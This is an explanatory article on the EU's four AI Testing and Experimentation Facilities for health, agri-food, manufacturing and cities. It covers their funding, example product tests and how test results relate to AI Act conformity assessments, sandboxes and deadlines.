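# The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI

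## What a Testing and Experimentation Facility is and how the four were funded

A Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) is a network of physical and virtual test sites where companies try out nearly finished AI and robotics products under realistic conditions before selling them. The European Union co-funds four of them, one per sector: TEF-Health for health care, agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities and communities. The four projects started on 1 January 2023 with a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. Half of that money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's 2021-2027 programme for funding the deployment of digital technology rather than research. The partners had to find the other half from national or regional budgets, other EU funds or their own resources.

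### What makes a site a TEF

The European Commission's planning-stage background paper *AI Reference Testing and Experimentation facilities for the manufacturing sector* (2020) defines a TEF as infrastructure with particular expertise in testing mature technology for a given sector "under real or close to real conditions". Its examples include a smart hospital, an experimental farm and a road corridor for automated driving. The Commission still describes the facilities in much the same way on its website, and adds that they are open to technology providers across Europe. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

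The facilities are divided by sector because each sector's tests need a different kind of place. *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a notice that the European robotics association euRobotics published before applications opened, gives the examples of a farming site, which has to be close to a farm, and a health site, which could develop around a university hospital. Within each sector, one consortium holds one grant and runs several nodes, which are national or regional groups of test sites. A node can bring in smaller sites, called satellites, such as individual test farms.

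The Commission uses "mature" to mean Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) 6 to 8, on a scale that runs from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a product proven in operation. For an imagined robot that carries medicines between hospital wards, level 1 would be only a principle, such as a way to work out position from camera images. At level 4, a rough prototype can navigate the inventors' laboratory, and at level 5 its main components work in a setting that resembles a hospital. A TEF becomes useful at level 6, when the company demonstrates a working prototype in a realistic setting, such as a model ward with beds, lifts and people in the way. At level 7, the prototype carries medicines in a working hospital. At level 8, the robot is complete, in the form the company plans to sell, and has passed its tests. The European Commission's *Cloud Data and TEF* (2022), the call for proposals that led to the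 four projects, equates level 8 with readiness for the market. Level 9 is everyday use, which is outside a TEF's remit.

The boundaries are less strict in health. The Commission also wanted the health TEF to support products that had, or were about to receive, the CE marking, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. These products could use the TEF before moving on to large-scale pilots.

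In a footnote to the call, the European Commission told applicants to read a "real-world scenario" as one "very close to real-world conditions", so a model factory qualifies. Every node must offer providers both in-person and remote access, and the remote access can include simulation. A product that a company says passed real-world testing at a TEF may therefore have been tested in a working hospital or in a mock-up of one.

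At the node, staff integrate the product into the test environment, run the trials, judge how mature the technology is and write a validation report. They concentrate on technical qualities (accuracy, robustness, safety and security) and on what users will notice, such as ease of use and fit with how they already work. The Commission wanted staff to address business plans and legal compliance only where necessary.

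Nodes must accept providers from any Member State, and from the non-EU countries associated with the Digital Europe Programme, on open and non-discriminatory terms, regardless of which government helped to pay for the site.

### The gap between laboratory and market

Laboratory tests leave out much of what makes a farm or a hospital ward difficult, and few small technology companies have their own farm or ward to test in. The Commission and the Member States addressed this problem in their 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI. They argued that experiments in real environments are an important step in bringing technology to market, and that Europe should build a limited number of large shared sites to avoid paying for the same thing several times. The 2022 call gives a more detailed economic case for manufacturing. Realistic factory tests need heavy investment and several kinds of expertise, so a shared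 site spares each company the expense. The money was to go mainly into upgrading existing sites.

The most concrete example comes from health. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facility for Agri-Food* (2022), which covers all four sectors despite its title, says that during the Covid-19 crisis developers had many potential solutions already prototyped or tested in laboratories, but health services could not deploy them because they lacked both real-life testing and certification. The text names none of these products, so it is hard to tell how many there were or whether testing or certification was the bigger obstacle. The distinction between the two obstacles matters because a TEF can provide tests but not certificates.

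There was also a gap in funding. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), a report on the programme's interim evaluation, the EU had research programmes before 2021 but none specifically for deploying digital technology. This is a funder's account of why its own programme was necessary, but the claim is plausible because a research grant can end with a working prototype, and a hospital needs to know more than that the prototype works before buying.

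### From workshops to launch

The Commission worked out the details with experts and national delegations. Its *Workshops on reference testing and experimentation facilities for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists five meetings in January 2020, on agriculture, manufacturing, health and care, cities and logistics, and "edge AI", which runs on or near the device that collects the data. Edge AI later became a separate strand of the Digital Europe Programme, with its own facility, which is not one of the four.

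A second round of workshops followed in 2021. At the workshop on cities, on 21 June, two Commission officials set out the choice between funding individual facilities and funding networks. Huet and Markidou (2021), in *Testing and Experimentation Facilities under DEP*, conceded that a network proposal is harder to assemble, but preferred networks because they would give users a single point of access and let sites specialise. They thought separate grants might produce national facilities with little to connect them.

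The call opened on 22 February 2022 and closed on 17 May. Consortia needed at least four independent applicants from four countries, or three applicants from three countries for the cities facility. The projects began in January 2023, and on 27 June the Commission, Member States and 128 partners from research, industry and public organisations launched them at an event in Copenhagen. Some services were due to start in July 2023 and the rest by January 2024. In March 2024 the four projects, under the joint name xTEF, held an event in Berlin to announce that they were open for business.

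In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that EU-funded AI infrastructure, including testing facilities, had been slow to start. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) described the TEFs and its other AI infrastructure as fully operational as of March 2024. But it also listed the TEFs among several schemes "in different phases of implementation" whose benefits would appear over the coming months and years. The auditors have a point about timing, since full services opened about five years after the Coordinated Plan.

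The facilities were also much smaller than the plan had suggested. In 2018 the Commission envisaged around €1.5 billion from the Digital Europe Programme for AI test sites, which Member States would match to reach €3 billion. The four facilities received well under a tenth of that total, although it was meant to cover the whole supply chain, including quantum and brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") computing components, and areas such as security that have no TEF.

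### Where the €220 million comes from

In the call, the European Commission set aside €110 million, with €30 million each for health, agri-food and manufacturing and €20 million for cities. It expected each node to cost about €10 million over the life of the project, with Digital Europe paying up to half. If the networks had no satellites, it expected roughly six nodes in each of the three larger ones and four in the cities network. Those 22 nodes would cost about €220 million, half of which is the €110 million set aside. The node figures were for planning, and consortia could depart from them.

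Some reports credit the EU, or the Commission, with the whole €220 million. The European Office of Cyprus does so in its headline, *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry*, but the text correctly gives the Commission's contribution as €110 million over five years. The projects' joint press release, FBK's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, attributes the €220 million to the Commission, more than half of the Member States and the 128 partners together. (FBK, the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, coordinates agrifoodTEF.) The European Commission also puts the Digital Europe share at half of each facility's budget on the website of its innovation-hub network.

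Digital Europe provides half of the funding, and the other half can include money from other EU funds, chiefly the European Regional Development Fund and the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU set up in 2021 in response to the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU's total contribution may therefore be higher than the €110 million from Digital Europe.

Charité, the Berlin university hospital that leads TEF-Health, reproduces the Commission's answers to applicants in its *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. According to this document, Digital Europe reimburses 50% of each partner's eligible costs, including staff, software, digital infrastructure and hardware such as robots, but not buildings. If a hospital spends €2 million on eligible work, Digital Europe pays €1 million and the hospital has to cover the rest from sources such as a regional ministry and its own budget. A partner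 may not charge the same cost to two funders, and auditors check for this.

Partners had to arrange the second half of their funding before they applied. Each proposal had to include letters from the co-funders stating who would pay how much to whom, and the partner bore the risk if the money later failed to arrive. The rule gave national governments considerable influence over who could take part. Huet and Markidou gave the example of a hypothetical consortium that a Portuguese partner could not easily join because its sector had no national support. Partners without such support could use private money or their own funds, if they had them.

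Public co-funding also affects what users pay. The EU restricts State aid, meaning public support that favours particular companies, and the Commission treated the national half of the budget as aid that the TEFs must pass on to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Each TEF therefore draws up a price list. If an SME gets a service listed at €20,000 for free, it has received €20,000 in aid. In 2021 the Commission planned to cap such free use at €200,000 per organisation over three years. Larger companies pay the list price.

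### How a TEF differs from other EU bodies and schemes

People most easily confuse TEFs with European Digital Innovation Hubs (EDIHs), regional advice centres that help firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. The Commission had set up more than 150 EDIHs by the end of 2024, and it calls their main service "test before invest". A company still developing a hospital robot would go to a TEF, while a clinic wondering whether to buy a finished one would go to an EDIH.

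AI Factories are meant to give start-ups and other organisations access to supercomputers for developing AI. The European Commission counted 19 of them in December 2025, all being deployed. Some TEF nodes may also arrange access to supercomputers, but only when a test requires it.

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under the supervision of a public authority. Only the authority can set up a sandbox. A TEF may lend the authority premises, equipment and technical staff.

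A notified body is an independent organisation that a Member State designates to assess whether certain products meet legal requirements. Being a TEF does not confer this status, and the Commission told applicants that TEFs should not be seen as replacing certification bodies. In their launch press release, as FBK published it, the projects blurred this distinction by calling themselves a "safety filter" between technology and citizens, offering "testing and approval as a service" and inviting comparison with Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars. The Euro NCAP comparison conveys the idea of realistic trials, but "safety filter" is misleading because a TEF has no power to keep a product off the market.

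The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, deals with general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other applications. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that from 2 August 2026 the Office could demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and request access to them. Companies that did not comply could be fined up to 3% of global turnover.

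The Commission designed the TEFs to test products in the settings where they will be used. The uses listed in its 2022 call include tumour detection, robot-assisted surgery and flexible factory production. Engineers testing a hospital chatbot at a TEF would check whether its answers are accurate and whether nurses can use it on a busy ward. They would not normally investigate whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Evaluators look for such dangerous capabilities in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Digital Europe work programme for 2025 to 2027 does fund the integration of generative AI into the TEFs, but as part of an effort to get businesses and public services to use the technology.

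## The four facilities and what they test

The four facilities publish catalogues to help companies find a service that fits their product. agrifoodTEF's *Catalogue of Services* has 245 entries, each with the partner that offers the service, its location and the kinds of farming it suits. In one entry, a Polish research institute offers to measure the noise, electrical safety and radio emissions of farm machinery, at the customer's premises if necessary.

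Companies unsure which service they need can ask the helpdesk of CoordinaTEF, the EU-funded project that coordinates the four TEFs and runs their shared website. The technology company Trust-IT Services dates the project's launch to 11 October 2024, seven months after the facilities announced they were open. According to *CoordinaTEF*, a page from Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, the project's main job is to find problems the four facilities share, so that they do not each pay to solve them.

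### From request to report

TEF-Health describes its procedure in the most detail. According to Charité, the company deals directly with the institution that will run the test, such as a hospital. The institution accepts the request, negotiates the work and signs a contract. Under the contract, the company keeps its existing intellectual property and whatever it creates during testing. Afterwards, both sides fill in an evaluation form and the company gets a statement of the State aid it has received. TEF-Health also issues calls for applications, each with its own deadline.

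The two sides then need a test plan. agrifoodTEF divides a physical test into the environment, the protocol (which tests to run, and how) and the metrics for judging the results. For a weeding robot, the environment might be a beet field with a known number of weeds. The protocol might require ten passes at a fixed speed, half of them on wet soil. The metrics might be the share of weeds removed and the share of beets damaged. agrifoodTEF offers help with each as a separate service. Politecnico di Milano, for example, designs protocols remotely for customers in any branch of farming.

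### Who may apply and what they pay

TEF-Health accepts applications from research organisations as well as companies, but the conditions for a subsidy are narrower. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in every TEF except AI-MATTERS. It offers the subsidised price only to privately owned, profit-making start-ups and SMEs in the EU that have an AI prototype, robot or drone and are aiming for technology readiness levels (TRL) 6 to 8. They must confirm that they qualify before they buy.

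LNE takes the discount directly off the price. The discount can apply to simulations, trials in real environments, cybersecurity tests, training and help with planning an evaluation. LNE also lists certification of AI processes, so an individual partner may offer certification even though a TEF is not a certification body.

The discount counts as State aid, but the EU's General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments give such aid to SMEs without the Commission's approval in each case, provided they respect the regulation's limits and record the amounts. TEF-Health calculates the exact price only when a company requests a service, so these figures are invented. If a node lists a test at €20,000 and gives an SME 75% off, the SME pays €5,000 and receives €15,000 in aid. It could buy thirteen such tests in three years without exceeding the planned ceiling of €200,000.

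Each country's price list reflects local costs, so the same test could cost more in one country than in another and use up more of an SME's allowance. The Commission also expected companies to pay their own travel expenses.

### Coordinators and budgets

In March 2024 xTEF put the funding at about €60 million per facility, which would total €240 million, €20 million more than the combined budget. The cities project, CitCom.ai, accounts for the difference. València Innovation Capital, one of its partners, gives the project's total budget as just under €40 million, while the Commission had set aside €20 million for cities.

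The €60 million figure is about right for each of the other three facilities. The European Commission lists €30 million of EU co-funding for agrifoodTEF, and the partners add a similar amount. The table's totals for TEF-Health and AI-MATTERS are based on the €30 million that the Commission planned for each.

| Facility | Coordinator | Total budget | Examples of test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | Charité, Berlin | about €60 million (planned) | simulated operating room in Lyon |
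| agrifoodTEF | FBK, Trento | about €60 million | Danish laboratory that imitates food factories |
| AI-MATTERS | CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission | about €60 million (planned) | industrial production testbed in Prague |
| CitCom.ai | imec, a research centre in Leuven | €40 million | street-lighting testbed, city "living labs" |

*xTEF* (Taisch, Cimati and colleagues, 2025), the record of a meeting the four projects held in Milan in 2025, names the coordinators' institutions. The Technical University of Denmark led CitCom.ai at its launch but no longer does.

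CoordinaTEF's website has the fullest accounts of individual tests, under the heading "Success stories", so it is unlikely to include tests that ended a product's prospects. All the cases below come from the projects themselves or from the Commission, which funds them.

### TEF-Health

TEF-Health had 51 partners at its launch, according to FBK's *Europe launches four large-scale AI test facilities* (2023). They included notified bodies and metrology (measurement) authorities. The project covers machine learning for medical images, brain simulation, and robots for surgery and rehabilitation. Each national node has a lead who approves calls, signs contracts and reports to the relevant ministry.

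One of its customers is KERANOVA, a French company that has developed FemtoMatrix, a robotic platform for cataract surgery. The platform combines a laser, a scanner that produces cross-sectional images of the eye, and a robotic arm. It helps the surgeon cut a circular opening in the capsule around the lens and break up the lens. EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce the risk of harm from users' mistakes as far as possible, so KERANOVA had to show that surgeons could use the robot safely.

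CoordinaTEF's *Proving a Cataract Surgery Robot Is Safe in Surgeons’ Hands* explains how the relevant international standard, IEC 62366-1, divides this work. During development, manufacturers run "formative" studies to find where users make mistakes, and change the design accordingly. A "summative" evaluation at the end must demonstrate that the manufacturer has controlled the known risks. KERANOVA needed a summative evaluation run by people outside its development team.

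Station H, the testing centre of Lyon's public hospitals, recruited practising eye surgeons who matched the robot's intended users. Each surgeon performed a set of tasks with the robot in a simulated operating room. Staff filmed every session, sorted the problems into categories such as use errors and close calls, and compared the results with acceptance criteria set beforehand. The sessions tested how surgeons handle the robot, and a clinical study would be needed to find out whether patients see better after the operation.

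The design is good because the evaluators were independent and could not change the criteria partway through. CoordinaTEF says the findings strengthen KERANOVA's regulatory documents and its conversations with future clinical users. But it does not give the number of surgeons or errors, or state that the robot met every criterion, although its headline implies that it did.

TEF-Health's work can also be done entirely at a desk. Clinique Saint-Luc Bouge, a hospital in Namur, Belgium, is developing software that predicts urinary tract infections. According to CoordinaTEF's *Faster Detection of Urinary Tract Infections with AI*, engineers from CETIC, a Belgian computing research centre, reviewed the whole process behind the tool, from preparing the data to running the model in a hospital, to see whether it would stay reliable and staff could trace and reproduce its results once it left the development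 team. The hospital received useful advice for its prototype on exchanging data with other systems, making the predictions more robust and deploying the software. The review covered engineering practice, and CoordinaTEF reports no figures on how often the software detects an infection correctly.

### agrifoodTEF

According to the European Commission, agrifoodTEF has 34 partners in nine countries. Their services cover arable and livestock farming, horticulture, vineyards, tree crops and food processing. As an example of the project's work, the Commission describes a model that predicts how best to run sprinkler irrigation, but it names no company or site and gives no result. Two customers of the Polish and Danish nodes provide better evidence.

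The Polish company QZ Solutions sells SoilEO, a system that maps soil nutrients so that farmers can decide where to spread fertiliser and how much to use. SoilEO estimates the soil's magnesium, potassium, phosphorus and acidity from hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands. Laboratory analysis is the conventional way to measure these values, but it is slow and expensive across a whole farm. To check SoilEO's estimates, the company needed many soil samples with known locations and laboratory results.

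According to CoordinaTEF's *SoilEO*, two partners in the Polish node, the Poznań Institute of Technology and the regional farm advisory centre, provided more than 2,000 field samples, each with its coordinates and a laboratory analysis. They also provided photographs, digital maps and annotations. QZ Solutions compared SoilEO's predictions with the laboratory values and then refined its models.

CoordinaTEF reports that the models became markedly better at detecting nutrients, but gives no error rate from before or after. It also does not say whether the company kept some samples aside for a final check. Without one, the improvement could be partly an illusion, because a model tuned on a set of samples tends to do well on those samples even if it is no better on other farms. QZ Solutions considers SoilEO ready for use and expects at least 20 users by 2027. It is also testing the fertiliser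 maps in the field with agrifoodTEF, and those results should be better evidence of the product's value to farmers.

At the Danish node, the Copenhagen company XiniX AI tested Sprout, a soft robot that squeezes into pipes and other tight spaces in food factories to look for dirt, rust and contamination. The Danish Technological Institute built laboratory replicas of these spaces. According to CoordinaTEF's *Soft Robotics for Food Safety*, the institute and the company spent several months examining whether Sprout could move through them and whether its sensors reliably detected the hazards that factory safety standards cover. The institute recorded sensor readings, mechanical behaviour and failures. XiniX AI then redesigned the mechanism that retracts the robot and improved how its sensors work together.

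The redesign is the most convincing part of this account, because the tests found faults that the company could fix before customers encountered them. CoordinaTEF also says that factories no longer need long pilot periods before adopting Sprout. That seems premature, because the trials took place in a laboratory and Sprout has not yet worked in a live factory. A replica pipe may not contain the grease, steam and cleaning chemicals found in a real one.

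### AI-MATTERS

The manufacturing facility offered about 290 services in March 2024, according to its coordinator, Valentina Ivanova. CoordinaTEF's *AI-MATTERS at the AI, Data and Robotics Forum 2026 in Porto* groups them into four areas: optimising whole factories, interaction between people and robots, the circular economy (reusing and recycling materials), and newer technologies that support AI.

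One of its customers, SMAUT Technology, builds large autonomous mowing robots for solar parks, airports and industrial estates. Its chief executive says they maintain more than 80,000 hectares a year. Solar parks are difficult because the panels weaken or block satellite signals, so a mower underneath them needs another way to determine its position. Tall grass can hide obstacles, and people or vehicles may appear without warning.

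SMAUT is working on these problems with the Czech node at the Czech Technical University in Prague. The university's RICAIP testbed is normally used to test and prototype industrial production technology. CoordinaTEF's *Mowing Robots That Find Their Way Under Solar Panels* describes how the partners trained AI models to recognise obstacles, locate the mower and map its surroundings. They also wrote control software that combines data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They plan to build a prototype, connect it to SMAUT's fleet software and test how well the whole system resists cyberattacks.

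CoordinaTEF gives no measurements, such as how far the mower strays from its path or how many obstacles it misses. But SMAUT has shown the work at an engineering fair in Brno and at the meeting in Milan.

Much of this is product development. The university team is helping to write the algorithms it tests, whereas KERANOVA went to Lyon for evaluators who had no part in designing its product. Both kinds of help are useful to a small company, and the Prague engineers probably understand the mower better for having worked on it. But a customer who hears that a product was "tested with a TEF" should ask whether the testers also helped develop it, because engineers who check their own algorithms are less likely to notice what they overlooked the first time.

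### CitCom.ai

*What is CitCom.ai?*, the project's home page, counts 32 partners in 11 EU countries. *Nodes & Countries* groups them into three "supernodes". The Nordic supernode works on energy, the environment and cybersecurity. The central one, in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France, works on mobility and logistics. The southern one works on secure connections between citizens and infrastructure.

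Many of the sites are places where people already live and work. The project's list of sites, *TEF Nodes*, includes the DOLL Living Lab, a testbed for energy-efficient lighting; an urban lab in Aarhus; and physical and digital testbeds in Tampere, Finland. In Sweden, the research institute RISE's partners include a private 5G network and a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defences. The Luxembourg research institute LIST helps cities decide where to put electric vehicle charging stations and whether solar panels on buses would be worthwhile.

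The European Commission's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai* presents the Flemish city of Mechelen as its clearest example. Mechelen wanted safer cycling and better cycle paths, so it set up an innovation challenge as a form of public procurement and invited companies to test their solutions in real conditions. The companies selected included XenomatiX, a Belgian specialist in high-precision mapping. This arrangement could spare a small company the common difficulty of having to start looking for a buyer after a successful trial.

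Gimic, which makes AI systems that automatically check the quality of manufactured goods, was the first customer for a risk assessment that RISE developed within CitCom.ai. RISE compared Gimic's system with the requirements of the AI Act. Gimic's project manager, Cederlund, says the company received a clear report on where it stood and what to do next. CitCom.ai's summary does not include the findings. The assessment evidently covered legal readiness, so a good report would not show that the system catches defective parts.

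Gimic's product is meant for factories, and SMAUT's mowers work outdoors among solar panels. It seems a company's choice of TEF can depend as much on which partner has the right equipment or expertise as on the sector in the facility's name.

### How the sector shapes the test

Privacy law affects where health AI can be tested. Charité says national datasets stay under the control of the hospitals or other bodies that hold them, and data may cross a border only with explicit authorisation. A company with a tool for reading scans may therefore find it easier to send its software to a hospital abroad than to obtain the hospital's scans. Patient safety is a reason to test in stages. A surgeon can make a mistake in a simulated operating room without hurting anyone, but only a study with patients can show whether a treatment works.

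Farm tests depend on the season. A developer of a weeding robot needs crops and weeds at the right stage of growth, and may have to wait until the next year if the robot is not ready in time. agrifoodTEF offers to prepare the soil and have particular plants at a given growth stage when the test begins. Its staff can also install power, weather sensors and a base station that makes satellite positioning more precise. Testers still learn little from a single season on one farm about how a robot would perform in a wet year or on different soil, which is a good reason to have sites in several countries. Food-processing robots such as Sprout work indoors, so they largely avoid the problem.

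Manufacturers need to know that a new system will work with their existing equipment and will not endanger the people beside it. CoordinaTEF's *Connecting AI Testing, Deployment and Scale-up for European Manufacturing* lists performance, reliability, safety and readiness for deployment as things to assess under realistic production conditions. Doing this on a factory's own line might stop production, so a separate testbed is attractive. The workforce is probably harder to reproduce there than the equipment, because someone who has spent months beside a robot may take shortcuts that a volunteer in a one-day trial would not.

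Developers don't control a public street or the people who use it. The Commission expected municipalities and public services, such as waste collection, to contribute data and infrastructure, and allowed them to join the consortium as partners. Companies can also begin testing away from the street. Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026) mentions traffic management platforms and digital twins, which are computer models of real places or systems. An engineer can use a digital twin to test how a new traffic-light program handles a bridge closure without delaying drivers. Cyclists who ignore the lights are harder to model, so testing with them requires a city that will let the company use a real junction.

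## What a test result counts for under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a good result at a TEF is only evidence and does not entitle a company to sell its product. The weight of that evidence depends on the product and on what the company does next. The Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical products and systems that identify people from a distance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Neither a TEF test nor time in an AI regulatory sandbox can replace this assessment.

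| | TEF test | Conformity assessment | AI regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | a TEF partner, such as a hospital or research institute | the provider, with a notified body where the law requires one | a public authority, usually national |
| Who can demand it | nobody under the Act; the provider orders it | the law, before a high-risk system goes on sale | nobody; the provider applies |
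| What comes out | a validation report | technical documentation, an EU declaration of conformity and, if a notified body took part, a certificate | written proof of the work done and an exit report |

A hospital or an investor may insist on a TEF test before spending money, but that is a commercial condition. Many TEF customers do not need a conformity assessment under the Act. QZ Solutions' soil maps, for example, do not appear to fall into any high-risk category, and Gimic's quality checks on factory goods probably don't either. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. For such products, a TEF report is mainly useful to the developer and its customers.

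### The Act's provisions on TEFs

The most direct reference to TEFs is in Article 58(3), the amended text of which appears in *Article 58*, part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. Sandbox authorities must direct participants, especially SMEs and start-ups, to TEFs and other sources of help "where relevant", but participants do not have to use them. Article 58(2) also requires the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes to make it easier to involve TEFs and notified bodies.

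The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but create no duties, describe a broader role for TEFs. Recital 145 says they should give technical and scientific support to notified bodies as well as providers. A notified body without a simulated operating room could turn to a TEF that has one. Recital 147 says the Commission should help the expert panels and laboratories involved in assessing medical devices get access to TEFs.

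A TEF could gain a more official role under Article 84, which requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These structures test products for market surveillance authorities (the bodies that check products on the market) and give independent advice. A TEF does not get this status automatically. The 2026 amendments left Article 84 unchanged and designated no TEF. The recitals of the Commission's November 2026 rules on sandboxes mention TEFs only as possible partners.

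### The deadlines now in force

The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the deadline for national sandboxes and the start of the main high-risk rules, both originally set for 2 August 2026. They said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, but many web pages still give the old date.

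Each Member State must now have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The TEFs' original five-year term runs until the end of 2027, so many of their first customers will have finished testing before they have to comply.

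Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, including cities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Self-assessment, notified bodies and standards

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. No outside assessor has to examine the software first, so a TEF report may be the only independent test in the file.

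Unlike providers of other systems in Annex III, providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's "common specifications" where those exist. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

Providers of most products in Annex I follow the procedure in the relevant safety law, which may require a notified body. Separate rules now apply to machinery, including the factory robots at AI-MATTERS and many farm robots. The European Parliament and Council of the EU moved most duties for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

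Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider still has to show that it followed the standard, and an authority can challenge the presumption with evidence.

Few providers can benefit from the presumption of conformity yet. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, mentions only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so meeting it doesn't show that a particular product is accurate enough. In the meantime,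 providers have to justify their own choice of tests and pass marks, and a TEF's advice may be especially useful for this. When the remaining standards are published, a TEF will be able to test products against them, but the presumption will come from meeting the standard, wherever the test takes place.

Article 42 contains a narrower presumption that fits the work of TEFs well. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it, authorities presume that the data meet the Act's requirement to take account of that setting. Test data from a TEF hospital could support such a claim, but not alone, because the training data must reflect the setting too.

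### What a sandbox exit report adds

In a sandbox, the provider and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises on legal questions as the work proceeds. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the exit report as a detailed account of the activities, results and lessons. If the provider asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

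The Commission set out the legal weight of these documents in detailed rules adopted on 10 November 2026. Leaving a sandbox does not count as approval and creates no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals published in *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. But the recitals say notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take the documents "positively" into account and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

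The Act does not require anyone to treat a TEF report this way, so the same test may carry more weight if a company does it as part of a sandbox plan, where the authority can record the result in the exit report. Limits on access to exit reports make confidentiality less of an obstacle. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that the Commission can read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and that publication needs the explicit consent of both the provider and the authority.

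The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains that sandbox participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are also protected from administrative fines under the Act, though they remain liable for harm to third parties. A company that tests at a TEF outside a sandbox does not have this protection.

### An example: software that reads scans

Suppose a small company has developed software that marks possible tumours on lung scans for a radiologist to check. The company and its results are invented, but the steps follow the law.

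The company begins by classifying its product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. Because the software is itself a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

It then arranges a test through TEF-Health. A partner hospital runs the software on 1,000 stored scans that the developers have never seen. Experienced radiologists have already established that 200 of the scans show a tumour. The software marks 180 of those 200, and also 80 of the 800 scans without a tumour. It has found 90% of the scans with a tumour, and 180 of the 260 scans it marked, or 69%, show one.

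The second figure would be much lower in a screening programme where only 1% of people have a tumour. With the same error rates, 1,000 scans would produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms would be correct. The hospital should therefore state in its report how it chose the scans, and the company must not present 69% as the figure for screening.

Much of this can go into the technical file. Annex IV requires a description of the test data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. If the hospital broke down the results by age, sex and type of scanner, the company can use them to describe the software's limits. A trial of radiologists using the software could show how often they notice its mistakes, which is relevant to the Act's human oversight requirement. Annex IV covers "all test reports", so on a plain reading the company must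 include bad results too.

The company can combine the documents for the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation in a single file. The Act also lets small companies present the AI Act material on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps.

The TEF test leaves a good deal of work for the company:

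- It must document where the training data came from and how it looked for bias.
- It needs a risk management process, a quality management system, instructions for users and a plan for monitoring the software after sale.
- It must complete the clinical evaluation that the Medical Device Regulation requires. The test on stored scans can contribute, but it can't show whether radiologists make better decisions with the software, so the company may need a clinical study.

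A notified body then examines the file and the quality management system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run tests itself if it is not satisfied with the company's tests. A well-designed test by an independent hospital should make both less likely.

The 2026 amendments let notified bodies for medical devices also assess products against the AI Act's requirements, provided that earlier checks have covered the bodies' independence and AI expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendments taking effect, that is, by late January 2028. A notified body must not assess a product that it helped to develop or advised on as a consultant. Some of TEF-Health's partners are notified bodies, so the company should check for conflicts of interest.

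If the software passes the assessment, the notified body issues a certificate. The company then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and can start selling the software. It must keep monitoring the software after that. If it retrains the model, the hospital's figures apply only to the old version.

A company that is ready to sell before 2 August 2028 needs the medical-device assessment, but the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until the company significantly changes the design. It would still be sensible to keep the TEF's test records in a form that suits Annex IV, since most companies eventually update their software.

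### Camera software on a real street

Software can be tested on stored medical scans without affecting a patient's treatment. A camera test on a real street involves people who happen to pass by, and the rules depend on what the software does. Software that only counts bicycles is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that identifies people from a distance is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists real-time use of this software by law enforcement in public places among the banned practices. The ban has narrow exceptions, but calling a project a test does not exempt it.

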